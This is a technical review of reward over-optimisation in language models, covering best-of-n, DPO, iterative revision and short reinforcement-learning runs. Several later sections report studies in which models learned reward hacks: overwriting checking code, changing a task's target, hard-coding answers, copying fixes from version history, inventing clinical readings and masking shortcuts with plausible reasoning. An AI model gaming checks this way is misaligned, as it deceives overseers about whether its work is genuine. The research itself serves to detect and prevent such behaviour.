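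### Penalising what the reward model finds unfamiliar

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the reward model's internal activations to measure how unfamiliar a response is. Their method, *caution*, trains a small network to predict those activations on ordinary responses from the policy. The predictions should be accurate for familiar kinds of response and poor for others. The method then subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each response's proxy score and picks the response with the highest result.

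They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter policy, using the OASST reward model as the proxy and correct answers as the gold measure. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tried it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

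| Test | Proxy score only | Caution only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Caution removed most of the fall in accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy still dropped 1.5 percentage points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' figures, although they write that it improved steadily with n. Their reported 15.5% gain is the relative difference between caution's best result and plain best-of-n's result at n = 512. The two methods differ by 9.6 percentage points at n = 512 and by only 3.3 at their respective peaks.

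When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to match a random network's output instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. This and the weak results of the KL rule suggest that the harmful responses are unusual more in their meaning, or in features the reward model uses, than in their exact wording.

The middle column complicates this explanation. Caution alone, which ignores the proxy score and picks the most familiar-looking response, did better than the combination on both harder tests. Familiarity must therefore be a sign of correctness in itself on these tasks, as similarity may have been in the earlier experiments.

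Formatting is part of the reason. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number in a particular format, and many of the answers that the reward model overrated were long explanations that didn't use it. Yu and colleagues note that most responses to the easier problems contain the right answer but don't always present it correctly. Caution can filter out the badly presented ones because the predictor was trained mostly on answers in the usual format. So some of the fall in accuracy may occur because the reward model doesn't take format into account, not because the reasoning is worse. Scoring the same answers with a more lenient checker would show how much.

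The paper's theorem doesn't establish the cause either. It assumes that responses are normally distributed and that both rewards are linear functions of them. The average gold reward is then a linear function of the proxy reward, so it can't rise and then fall. The theorem shows that caution can reduce a shortfall, but it doesn't cover the fall that caution reduced in the experiments.

### Errors that the gold model hides

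A proxy's total error can be split into two parts:

proxy − human intent = (proxy − gold) + (gold − human intent)

Experiments with a gold reward model measure only the first part. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The second part includes the gold model's mistakes about what raters prefer and the raters' own mistakes.

Proxies trained on the gold model's labels also learn its mistakes, and these shared errors can hide over-optimisation, as in the earlier padding example. With more data, the proxies copy the gold model more closely, including its mistakes. Aouad and colleagues' curve therefore shows how quickly small models learn to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. Human judgements of the same answers might level off much earlier.

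A reward model is also likely to be easier to imitate than people are. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model and all the proxies were versions of GPT-3, so the proxies were learning a fixed function that a network of the same kind already computed. Human raters disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. Aouad and colleagues simulated disagreement by drawing labels at random, with probabilities based on the gold model's scores, which changed 33.6% of them. But random changes average out as the data grow, unlike a bias that most raters share.

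Both problems probably make proxies look more reliable than they would be if they had learned from people. Jinnai and colleagues used proxies that were not trained on the gold model's labels, which avoids copying its mistakes directly, though the models may still share errors from similar training data.

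## Experiments with people, hidden tests and known answers as the gold measure

Studies that use people, hidden tests or known answers as the gold measure tend to cover narrower tasks or smaller values of n than studies that use a larger reward model. Their gold curves also vary more, since some rise and then fall while others only level off.

### Human judges

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used best-of-n to choose among up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, a drift of up to about 6.6 nats. A model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote the summaries, and human raters supplied the gold measure. The proxies were ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and three reward models trained on human comparisons. With ROUGE, human preference peaked at a smaller n and a much lower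 level than with any of the reward models, then declined faster.

ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from models trained only to imitate human summaries, and about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on pairs from models trained with human feedback. Guessing alone would make the gold curve level off, but the curve fell. Among the summaries ROUGE scored highest, a higher score must therefore have gone with lower quality.

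Training data for the newest reward models included summaries that best-of-n had selected with an earlier reward model, at n up to 512. This gave the newest models an advantage here, because raters had already corrected some of the errors that selection exploits. The models still favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other raters preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the largest of these reward models preferred it only 66% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, both figures were about 89%. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, which limited how much best-of-n could exploit this flaw.

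Reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model did more damage. As Stiennon and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, people's preference for the model's outputs rose and then fell, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

A year later, *WebGPT* found no such fall with best-of-n, but its largest n was 64. Each sample was a whole browsing session, in which a 175-billion-parameter model searched the web, collected quotations and wrote an answer. The reward model was trained on about 16,000 human comparisons. People preferred best-of-64 answers to ordinary answers 68% of the time, but preferred answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than using best-of-64 alone.

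*WebGPT* gives several possible reasons why best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 uses more compute per question, and its 64 sessions can visit many more websites, so the selection is made with hindsight about which searches were useful. The reward model was also trained mainly on ordinary samples and best-of-n winners, which may have made it more robust to selection than to reinforcement learning. Finally, reinforcement learning needs tuning. OpenAI's post on best-of-n mentions only the extra browsing, as a possible reason. If browsing is the main reason, much of the advantage comes from gathering more information, and best-of-n might not beat reinforcement learning on tasks without a search engine.

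Human preference may also overstate how good these answers were. Raters saw each answer with the passages it quoted, and *WebGPT* warns that this rewards picking sources that raters find convincing, even if those sources don't represent the evidence fairly. The reward model learned from the same kind of judgement, so it probably shared the error. Best-of-64 also produces only 3.2 nats of drift, less than half the distance Stiennon and colleagues covered.

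### Why weak tests impose a ceiling

For programming tasks, the proxy is often a small set of tests and the gold measure is a larger, hidden set. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*) studies a method that samples programs until one passes the small set, then returns it. This is best-of-n with a proxy that has only two scores, except that it returns nothing if no program passes.

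Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability r. Let c be the probability that a correct program passes the tests, and f the probability that an incorrect one does. A random program is then correct and passes with probability rc, and is incorrect and passes with probability (1 − r)f, so

accuracy among accepted programs = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that some program passes, but the tests can't separate the correct programs that pass from the incorrect ones. This accuracy is therefore an upper limit for the task.

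Stroebl and colleagues estimated these rates for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They found that r was 0.13 on hard tasks and 0.87 on easy ones. Every correct program passed the tests, and so did a quarter of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 programs for hard tasks, 130 would be correct and pass, and about 218 would be incorrect and pass. Only 37% of the accepted programs would therefore be correct, however many times the model tried. For easy tasks, 96% would be correct.

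They classed 58% of the tasks as easy and 42% as hard. Put into the formula, these rates give the following results.

| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Faulty program returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

The share of correct programs levels off near 72% and never falls. But programs accepted on later attempts are much less likely to be correct, because most of the tasks remaining by then are hard. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 84% are correct, compared with 42% of those that first pass on the third.

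Stroebl and colleagues write that false positives bend the curve downwards, but this happens only if returning a faulty program is worse than returning nothing. If a faulty program costs as much as a correct one is worth, the net value in the table peaks at two attempts. If it costs ten times as much, the best choice is not to try at all. (The paper's printed formula for expected value gives later attempts too much weight, because it uses updated probabilities of easy and hard tasks where the original ones belong. This doesn't change the best number of attempts.)

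Tests on real programs gave similar results. For each HumanEval task, Stroebl and colleagues drew 200 programs from each model and used a much larger test suite, HumanEval+, as the gold measure. When the penalty for a faulty program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models. In one false positive, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and the program also turned them into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because their lists contained only whole numbers.

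### Weaker models and weaker tests

On HumanEval and a second set of tasks, MBPP, weaker models had more faulty programs among those that passed. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited resampling. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicates the link between a model's accuracy and its false positives on the extended versions of both sets and on CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

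Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. The formula predicts much of the pattern without this assumption. If a quarter of every model's incorrect programs pass, accuracy among accepted programs is 63% for a model with r = 0.3 and 94% for one with r = 0.8, because the weaker model writes more incorrect programs. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that weaker models' mistakes are more likely to pass the tests, but the ceiling exists under either explanation.

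Better tests can raise the ceiling. For 90% of accepted programs on the hard tasks above to be correct, the tests would have to pass at most 1.7% of incorrect programs, instead of 25%. Adding more tests may not be enough. In the *Verification Trap* (2026) experiments, a language model wrote the tests used to select among 64 programs. When the model worked from a false premise about the task, extra tests barely reduced the number of avoidable wrong choices, because they rested on the same premise.

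Tests can also reject correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues excluded tasks where they saw this happen, so c was 1 in their experiments, but it may be common in practice. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) audited tests for coding agents and found 28 defects, of which 24 caused tests to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work.

If any incorrect programs pass the tests, rejecting correct ones also lowers the ceiling on accuracy. These rejections are often seen as the lesser problem because the model can try again, but that holds only if no incorrect program ever passes. On the hard tasks, if the tests rejected half of the correct programs, accuracy among accepted programs would drop from 37% to 23%. If correct programs were less likely to pass than incorrect ones, accepted programs would be worse than random samples, and the gold curve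 would fall as n grew.

The hidden tests can also have gaps. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed a benchmark's full test suite but failed on a new input that a language model had generated to find such errors. Accuracy measured with hidden tests may therefore be too high, and the true ceiling may be lower.

### Known answers in mathematics

In mathematics, known answers provide a gold measure with little effort, while the proxy is usually a model that scores the whole solution. In an experiment described in *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, small language models wrote many solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. A classifier learned from about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to recognise those with correct answers, and best-of-n then used its scores to choose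 solutions to 1,000 other problems. As n grew, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell.

The post presents these as quick results, so they are only modest evidence. But the design rules out human error or disagreement in the labels as the reason accuracy fell, because the classifier's training labels came from the same check of the final answer that served as the gold measure. Accuracy must have fallen because the classifier learned imperfectly from correct labels.

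*Rewarding Curse* (2025) finds that using a reward model can do harm on easy questions, and that reward models have trouble recognising wrong answers that the language model seldom gives. These rare wrong answers are a likely cause of the harm. Even when most answers to an easy question are correct, a large pool will probably include a rare mistake, and best-of-n returns it if the proxy scores it highest.

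Proxies can also fail when they select partial solutions. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a search method that uses a scoring model to decide which lines of reasoning to continue. With few samples, it beat repeated sampling without guidance, but its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and eventually it did worse. This happened with two 7-billion-parameter models, on both school and competition problems. A method can fall behind another in this way even while its own accuracy is still rising.

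A solution may also reach the correct final answer through bad reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic marking with manual checks of the whole solution. The manual checks gave lower accuracy, and the gap persisted as the number of samples, n, changed. If the gap is about the same size at every n, automatic marking makes the gold curve too high but hardly moves its peak.

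### Repeated revision

A model can also optimise a proxy by revising one response repeatedly. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this on 23 college application essays:

1. A language model acting as judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acted as author and revised the essay.
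3. The two steps repeated until there were five revisions.
4. People with a background in the humanities scored the drafts using the same criteria. Three people rated each draft, and nobody rated two drafts from the same series.

The experiment also varied whether the author and the judge could see one or three earlier rounds. This gave four settings and 92 series of drafts for each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

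With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell at the last revision. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores improved in the later drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less vulnerable, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

They also had GPT-3.5 score each draft separately, without the earlier conversation, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. This is hard to reconcile with their explanation that the author and judge share blind spots and drift towards essays that both overrate. If the essays alone had inflated the judge's scores, the separate scores should have risen too, so the conversation must be part of the cause.

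The gap between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even if the judge saw three. The judge might give drafts credit for following its earlier advice, but that wouldn't explain this result. With only 23 essays in each setting, the test could have missed a modest gap.

In best-of-n, the proxy scores each response independently of the others in the pool. In this experiment, the score also depended on the conversation so far, so it could rise even if the essay looked no better on its own. Anyone measuring over-optimisation through revision should therefore also score each draft without its history, which takes little extra work.

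*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a related experiment that did change the model's weights. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on school mathematics problems, with its own judgement of its answers as the reward. In three of five runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%. The share matching the known answer, which is the gold reward here, stayed near 24% rather than falling, and changed by at most three problems out of 256 in any run.

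Unlike the essays, these answers also fooled a separate judge. In one run, a smaller Qwen model accepted 35% of the wrong answers before training and 62% afterwards. In other runs, the reward came from a verifier that solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. It accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers both before and after training.

### Why some curves fall and others level off

| Study | Proxy | Gold measure | Gold curve |
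|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | ROUGE | Human preference | Early, low peak, then a fall |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reward models | Human preference | Higher peak at a larger n |
| *WebGPT* | Reward model | Human preference | Rise up to n = 64 |
| Stroebl and colleagues | Original tests | Larger hidden test suite | Levels off, but falls if faulty programs carry a cost |
| *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* | Classifier | Known answers | Often a rise, then a fall |
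| Pan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 as judge | Human scores | Fall at the last revision |

The kind of gold measure doesn't explain which curves fall. The best evidence comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who changed only the proxy, keeping the summarising model and the human gold measure the same. The gold measure peaked earlier and declined faster with ROUGE as the proxy than with the reward models. Results also vary among experiments that use known answers. With the old OASST reward model as the proxy, Huang and colleagues saw accuracy on school mathematics fall below its starting value, whereas Gui and colleagues found no clear fall on mathematics problems with any of their four reward models.

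The gold curve also depends on how finely the proxy scores responses. A pass-or-fail proxy gives the same score to every program that passes all the tests, so the curve levels off once one is found. With a reward model, a larger sample can nearly always include a response with a slightly higher score, so increasing n keeps favouring whatever the model overrates most. If developers used a reward model to choose among programs that had all passed, the gold curve could fall again even though the tests hadn't changed.

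The gold measure still affects how high the curve is and whether a fall is visible. For example, raters who find one-sided sources convincing would not notice web answers becoming less accurate, just as checking only the final answer misses faulty reasoning.

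## Small training runs as a cheaper test

A small training run changes the model's weights, unlike best-of-n, so its effects can build up over steps and carry over to new prompts. Researchers have three main ways to do such a run with a fraction of the compute that full reinforcement learning needs.

| Method | What the model learns from | Main cost | What it can show that best-of-n can't |
|---|---|---|---|
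| Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners | Responses that the proxy picked | n samples per prompt in each round, plus ordinary fine-tuning | Habits that carry over to new prompts and grow over rounds |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of responses, one marked as better | Fine-tuning alone, if the pairs already exist | Probability moving to responses outside the data |
| Short reinforcement learning | Its own rollouts, scored as it trains | Sampling and scoring at every step | A rare exploit becoming common |

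All three methods update either the whole model or an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Training an adapter takes less memory.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy's scores, but training can also depend on their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n but can give worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

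### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest scheme turns best-of-n into training data:

1. Run best-of-n on a set of prompts and keep the winners.
2. Fine-tune the model to imitate these winners.
3. Draw single responses from the new model on fresh prompts, and score them with the proxy and the gold measure.
4. To optimise harder, repeat the process with the new model in place of the reference policy.

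Meta used this scheme in rounds for *Llama 2* (2023), calling it rejection sampling fine-tuning. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates, and the smaller models learned from the best ones. For later versions, Meta ran PPO on the fine-tuned model before sampling again.

If the imitation is perfect, one response from the new model is equivalent to the best of n from the previous model, so each further round multiplies the effective number of samples by n. Let F be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given one. This share becomes Fⁿ in the new model's output after one round and (Fⁿ)ⁿ after two, the same as best-of-n². *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that M rounds are therefore equivalent to best-of-n^M. Eight rounds of best-of-4 use only 32 samples per prompt but correspond to best-of-65,536, or about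 10 nats by the usual formula, which few experimenters could reach by selection alone.

In practice, imitation is less reliable, especially for rare behaviour. Suppose the response that the proxy scores highest is an exploit with a probability of one in 100,000. Best-of-65,536 would return it 48% of the time. But a first training round with 10,000 prompts and four samples each has a 67% chance of never drawing it, which would leave the model no example of the exploit to imitate. Even if it is drawn, one example among 10,000 selected responses may have little effect.

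Retraining the proxy between rounds changes the test, because new labels can correct errors that earlier rounds exposed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this retraining over four rounds, using a policy of only 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 and 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. By the rearranged formula for the tilted policy, any policy π implies a score of β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant, for every response. DPO puts these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry model. For a pair in which people preferred A to B, it minimises

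−ln σ(β ln[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a lead in score into a probability of winning. The model doesn't generate any text during training.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these algorithms over-optimise. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven strengths of KL penalty. The largest models needed four A100 GPUs. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, on 256 prompts.

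For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as drift increased. With a weak KL penalty, most of the largest models did best within the first quarter of one pass through the data, or about 180 updates. A short run can therefore be enough to show the win rate falling.

The curves fitted the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

R = d × (α − β ln d), where d = √KL

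Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at a distance e times greater, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. In the best-of-n formula, it is only four times as large. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, did about as well. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for this particular law, though it is good evidence of over-optimisation.

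It also can't measure the usual proxy–gold gap, because there is no separate proxy. The closest substitute is the score implied by the policy. Within each model size, neither the accuracy of that score in ranking pairs of summaries nor the training loss was visibly related to the win rate, so a developer tracking only those two measures would have missed the fall in win rate.

The loss constrains only the responses that appear in the comparisons, so it allows a kind of failure that best-of-n rules out. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, A, B and C, where the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Any policy that makes A and B equally likely minimises the loss, including one that almost always writes C, which appears in no comparison. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to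 sequences outside the data.

The smallest language model drifted furthest and over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest over-optimised less. This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, but they kept the proxy reward model fixed. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. A small DPO run may therefore make a larger one look riskier than it is.

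Rafailov and colleagues also tried correcting for length with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the win rate at each level of drift, but the win rate still rose and then fell as drift increased, and the correction may have made the fall worse. At low drift, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. Length explained more of the implied score in smaller models and in models with less drift. A small, short run may therefore exaggerate the role of length and miss whatever a larger model exploits instead.

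Researchers can also collect new responses and labels between rounds of DPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that this gives consistently higher win rates than a single pass over fixed data, but generating and labelling responses each round takes more resources.

### Using DPO to test a particular proxy

DPO can test a chosen proxy if the proxy determines which response in each pair is better. *How to post-train on a surrogate* does this for clinical notes and measures proxy and gold scores separately. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. A second Qwen model, the judge, scored how complete the notes were. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the gold scores and counted invented facts.

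The judge had a serious flaw. It gave full marks to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other made-up readings, although the doctor had said during the appointment only that the patient's vital signs looked normal.

Before training, another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing gold scores for eight ordinary notes. The revised judge then ranked a fixed pool of 256 notes to produce 32 comparisons. The table gives averages over three seeds, measured on appointments not used in training.

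| DPO updates | Original judge's score | Gold score | Notes with three or more invented readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.839 | 0.663 | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.860 | 0.589 | 15.1% |
| 128 | 0.875 | 0.563 | 19.8% |

The model learned to invent readings and did so for new patients. Best-of-n can't show this learning because it only selects outputs from a fixed model. It might still have exposed the judge's flaw, since 64 ordinary notes would include about one with several invented readings.

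Training too long on too little data is unlikely to explain these results, even though the model had seen each comparison about eight times by 128 updates. A second set of runs, with the same pool of notes and the same number of updates but a better judge, ended with a gold score of 0.658, and only 1.0% of notes contained three or more invented readings.

The better judge came from *envelope sampling*, a way of choosing which outputs to give expensive labels. It first trains a model against the original judge, then samples notes from that model, giving extra weight to those the model rarely writes. Eight notes chosen this way revealed the invented readings much more clearly than eight ordinary ones.

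A companion experiment applied exact tilting to questions with two possible answers, where the judge rewarded agreement with the user's mistaken belief. Tilting raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 gold labels on ordinary answers, because 97% of those answers were correct and did not show the flaw. With 256 labels from envelope sampling, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

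The clinical result varied a lot between seeds, and one seed produced 26 of the 38 bad notes at 128 updates. The gold scores also came from a language model instead of physicians, so they may share some of the judge's errors, although numbers that appear nowhere in a transcript are relatively easy to check.

### Reinforcement learning with a planted loophole

Of the cheaper tests, a short reinforcement learning run is the most similar to full training. Researchers choose tasks with exact answers, leave in a known way to cheat, and train a small model for a few hundred steps. They give the same reward for solving a task honestly as for cheating successfully, and record how often the model does each.

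*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on a number game. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and another with the code that checks the answer. It returns both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned check passes. The true reward, which is not used in training, is 1 only if the answer is correct for the original numbers and target. A response with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0 is a hack.

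Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. In one case, the 3B model failed to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it wrote an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. As developers often do, they kept only the solutions that passed the check, 15,599 in all. About 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating. Models still hardly cheated after this fine-tuning, but some quickly began to during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had hardly cheated without the fine-tuning, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

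Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the same training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, so the examples had caused the earlier hacking. They also determined the type of hack. The fine-tuned 7B model replaced the checking code, as o4-mini had sometimes done, whereas the 3B model without fine-tuning changed the problem.

The cheating also spread to other tasks. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% after both stages of training. Here the model hard-coded expected answers instead of replacing the check. Each experiment took at most 60 hours on two A40 GPUs.

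*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a much less successful attempt. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker supplies the gold measure. The problem descriptions contain hints that could help a model work out the exploit. The group mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

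Hacking explained only part of even the small gap between the two checkers' scores. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task, with bugs that the flawed checker's tests had missed. A difference between proxy and gold reward shows that the proxy is wrong, but someone has to read the programs to find out whether the model exploited it.

EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%.

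An open environment built on problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, gave the opposite result with a smaller Qwen 3 model. Its one loophole is the self-written test function that Deng and colleagues also use. Before training, Qwen 3 4B exploited it, or tried to, in 0.09% of responses. The model began to hack regularly after 80 to 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After 200 steps, which took about 12 GPU-hours, 79% of its responses to new problems were hacks, averaged over three seeds. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests.

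Random seeds mattered most when the developers added safeguards. When they removed responses that a language-model judge flagged as cheating, two of three runs that differed only in their random seed learned to hack. Across the safeguards, most runs either did not hack or jumped to a hacking rate of 40–60%. An average over such runs matches none of them, so the share of runs that hacked is more informative.

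### How realistic planted loopholes and primed models are

A planted loophole makes hacking easy to measure because the researchers know what to look for. It also makes hacking easier to learn. In the LeetCode environment, the same trick works on every problem and the prompt names the function to replace. In EleutherAI's set, a trick that works on one problem often fails on the next, which may be why the Qwen models learned so little. The time a small model takes to find a planted loophole is therefore weak evidence of how long a large model would take to find an unknown one.

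Loopholes that nobody planted can look different. In *Maco-RL* (2026), coding agents in training retrieved the correct fix from a project's version history or copied working code left elsewhere in the environment. A monitor that only looked for altered tests would have missed both. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes another unplanted loophole. When a task has few possible answers, such as true or false, a model can earn reward through a shortcut while writing plausible reasoning that hides it.

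A model primed with examples of cheating doesn't have to discover the cheat for itself, so such a run can show whether reinforcement learning amplifies a known exploit, but not how likely the model is to find one. EleutherAI's fine-tuning on 371 deliberate exploits has this limitation. The contamination in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment is more realistic, because o4-mini cheated without being asked and an ordinary filter let the examples through. Developers who train on another model's output could easily make the same mistake.

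*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that DPO with a strong pull towards the reference policy makes reward hacking worse in later reinforcement learning. A small run should therefore follow the same earlier training as the full run, or at least a scaled-down version of it.

### What a null result is worth

A small run that shows no hacking is evidence only against exploits the model had a fair chance of producing during it. The LeetCode runs sampled 51,200 responses each. The initial rate of hacks or attempts was 0.09%, so each run would include about 46 of them even if training never changed the model. An exploit with a probability of one in 100,000 per response would have a 60% chance of never appearing. If none of 51,200 independent responses contains an exploit, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about one in 17,000. A full run samples many more responses,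 so it could still turn up an exploit that rare.

Variation between seeds makes a null result even weaker evidence. If a training recipe leads to hacking in a third of runs, a single run will show no hacking two-thirds of the time, and three runs will all show none about 30% of the time.

The model may also be unable to carry out the exploit, in which case a null result is not evidence about how a stronger model would behave. Researchers can check this by telling the model to cheat. If it still fails, the test was too hard for it. If it succeeds only when told to, as Qwen 3 32B often did, the null result is better evidence about whether that model is inclined to cheat, though not about whether other models are.

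A second check is to prime a copy of the model by fine-tuning it on data that includes some cheating examples before the run. This tests whether the run is long enough to amplify an exploit the model already knows. If the share of cheating examples is too small, the check can miss amplification that a larger share would reveal. When 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples showed cheating, Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time after reinforcement learning. In a separate test with a smaller dataset, 5% was enough to raise the rate to about 80%.

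## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same proxy

Developers test a proxy with best-of-n to predict how a policy trained on that proxy would behave. The direct way to check this prediction is to run both best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same proxy and compare the results. Few researchers have done this, because it requires the training runs that best-of-n is meant to replace.

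### Two gold curves for one proxy

Gao and colleagues took the proxies from their best-of-n experiment, which had learned from a larger reward model's labels, and also trained policies on them with PPO. The gold reward again rose and then fell, this time along the curve that Rafailov and colleagues later fitted to DPO:

R = d × (α − β ln d), where d = √KL

In the PPO runs, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, so the benefit of a larger proxy appeared only in β. The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats after a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79. The formula's slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there. A forecast fitted only to a run's first steps would therefore rely on the formula where it may not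 hold.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold reward and to decline from it. But the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

However, reinforcement learning started with a larger proxy–gold gap than best-of-n, so it needed a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward. It later peaked at a higher gold reward. A developer who used the best-of-n curve to estimate a reinforcement learning run's gold reward from its proxy reward would have overestimated it early on and underestimated the eventual peak. The plot stops at a proxy reward of 1.6 for reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the curves stay similar beyond that.

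The higher peak isn't a general rule, since best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning in *WebGPT*, though perhaps only because of the extra browsing.

### Why KL divergence can't compare the methods

KL divergence counts every change in a policy, including changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. Suppose the reference policy chooses randomly between single and double quotation marks at ten places in an answer. A trained policy that always uses double marks has a KL divergence of 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, from the reference. The usual formula gives about the same divergence for best-of-2,800 sampling, yet the trained policy's answers are no better or worse than the reference policy's.

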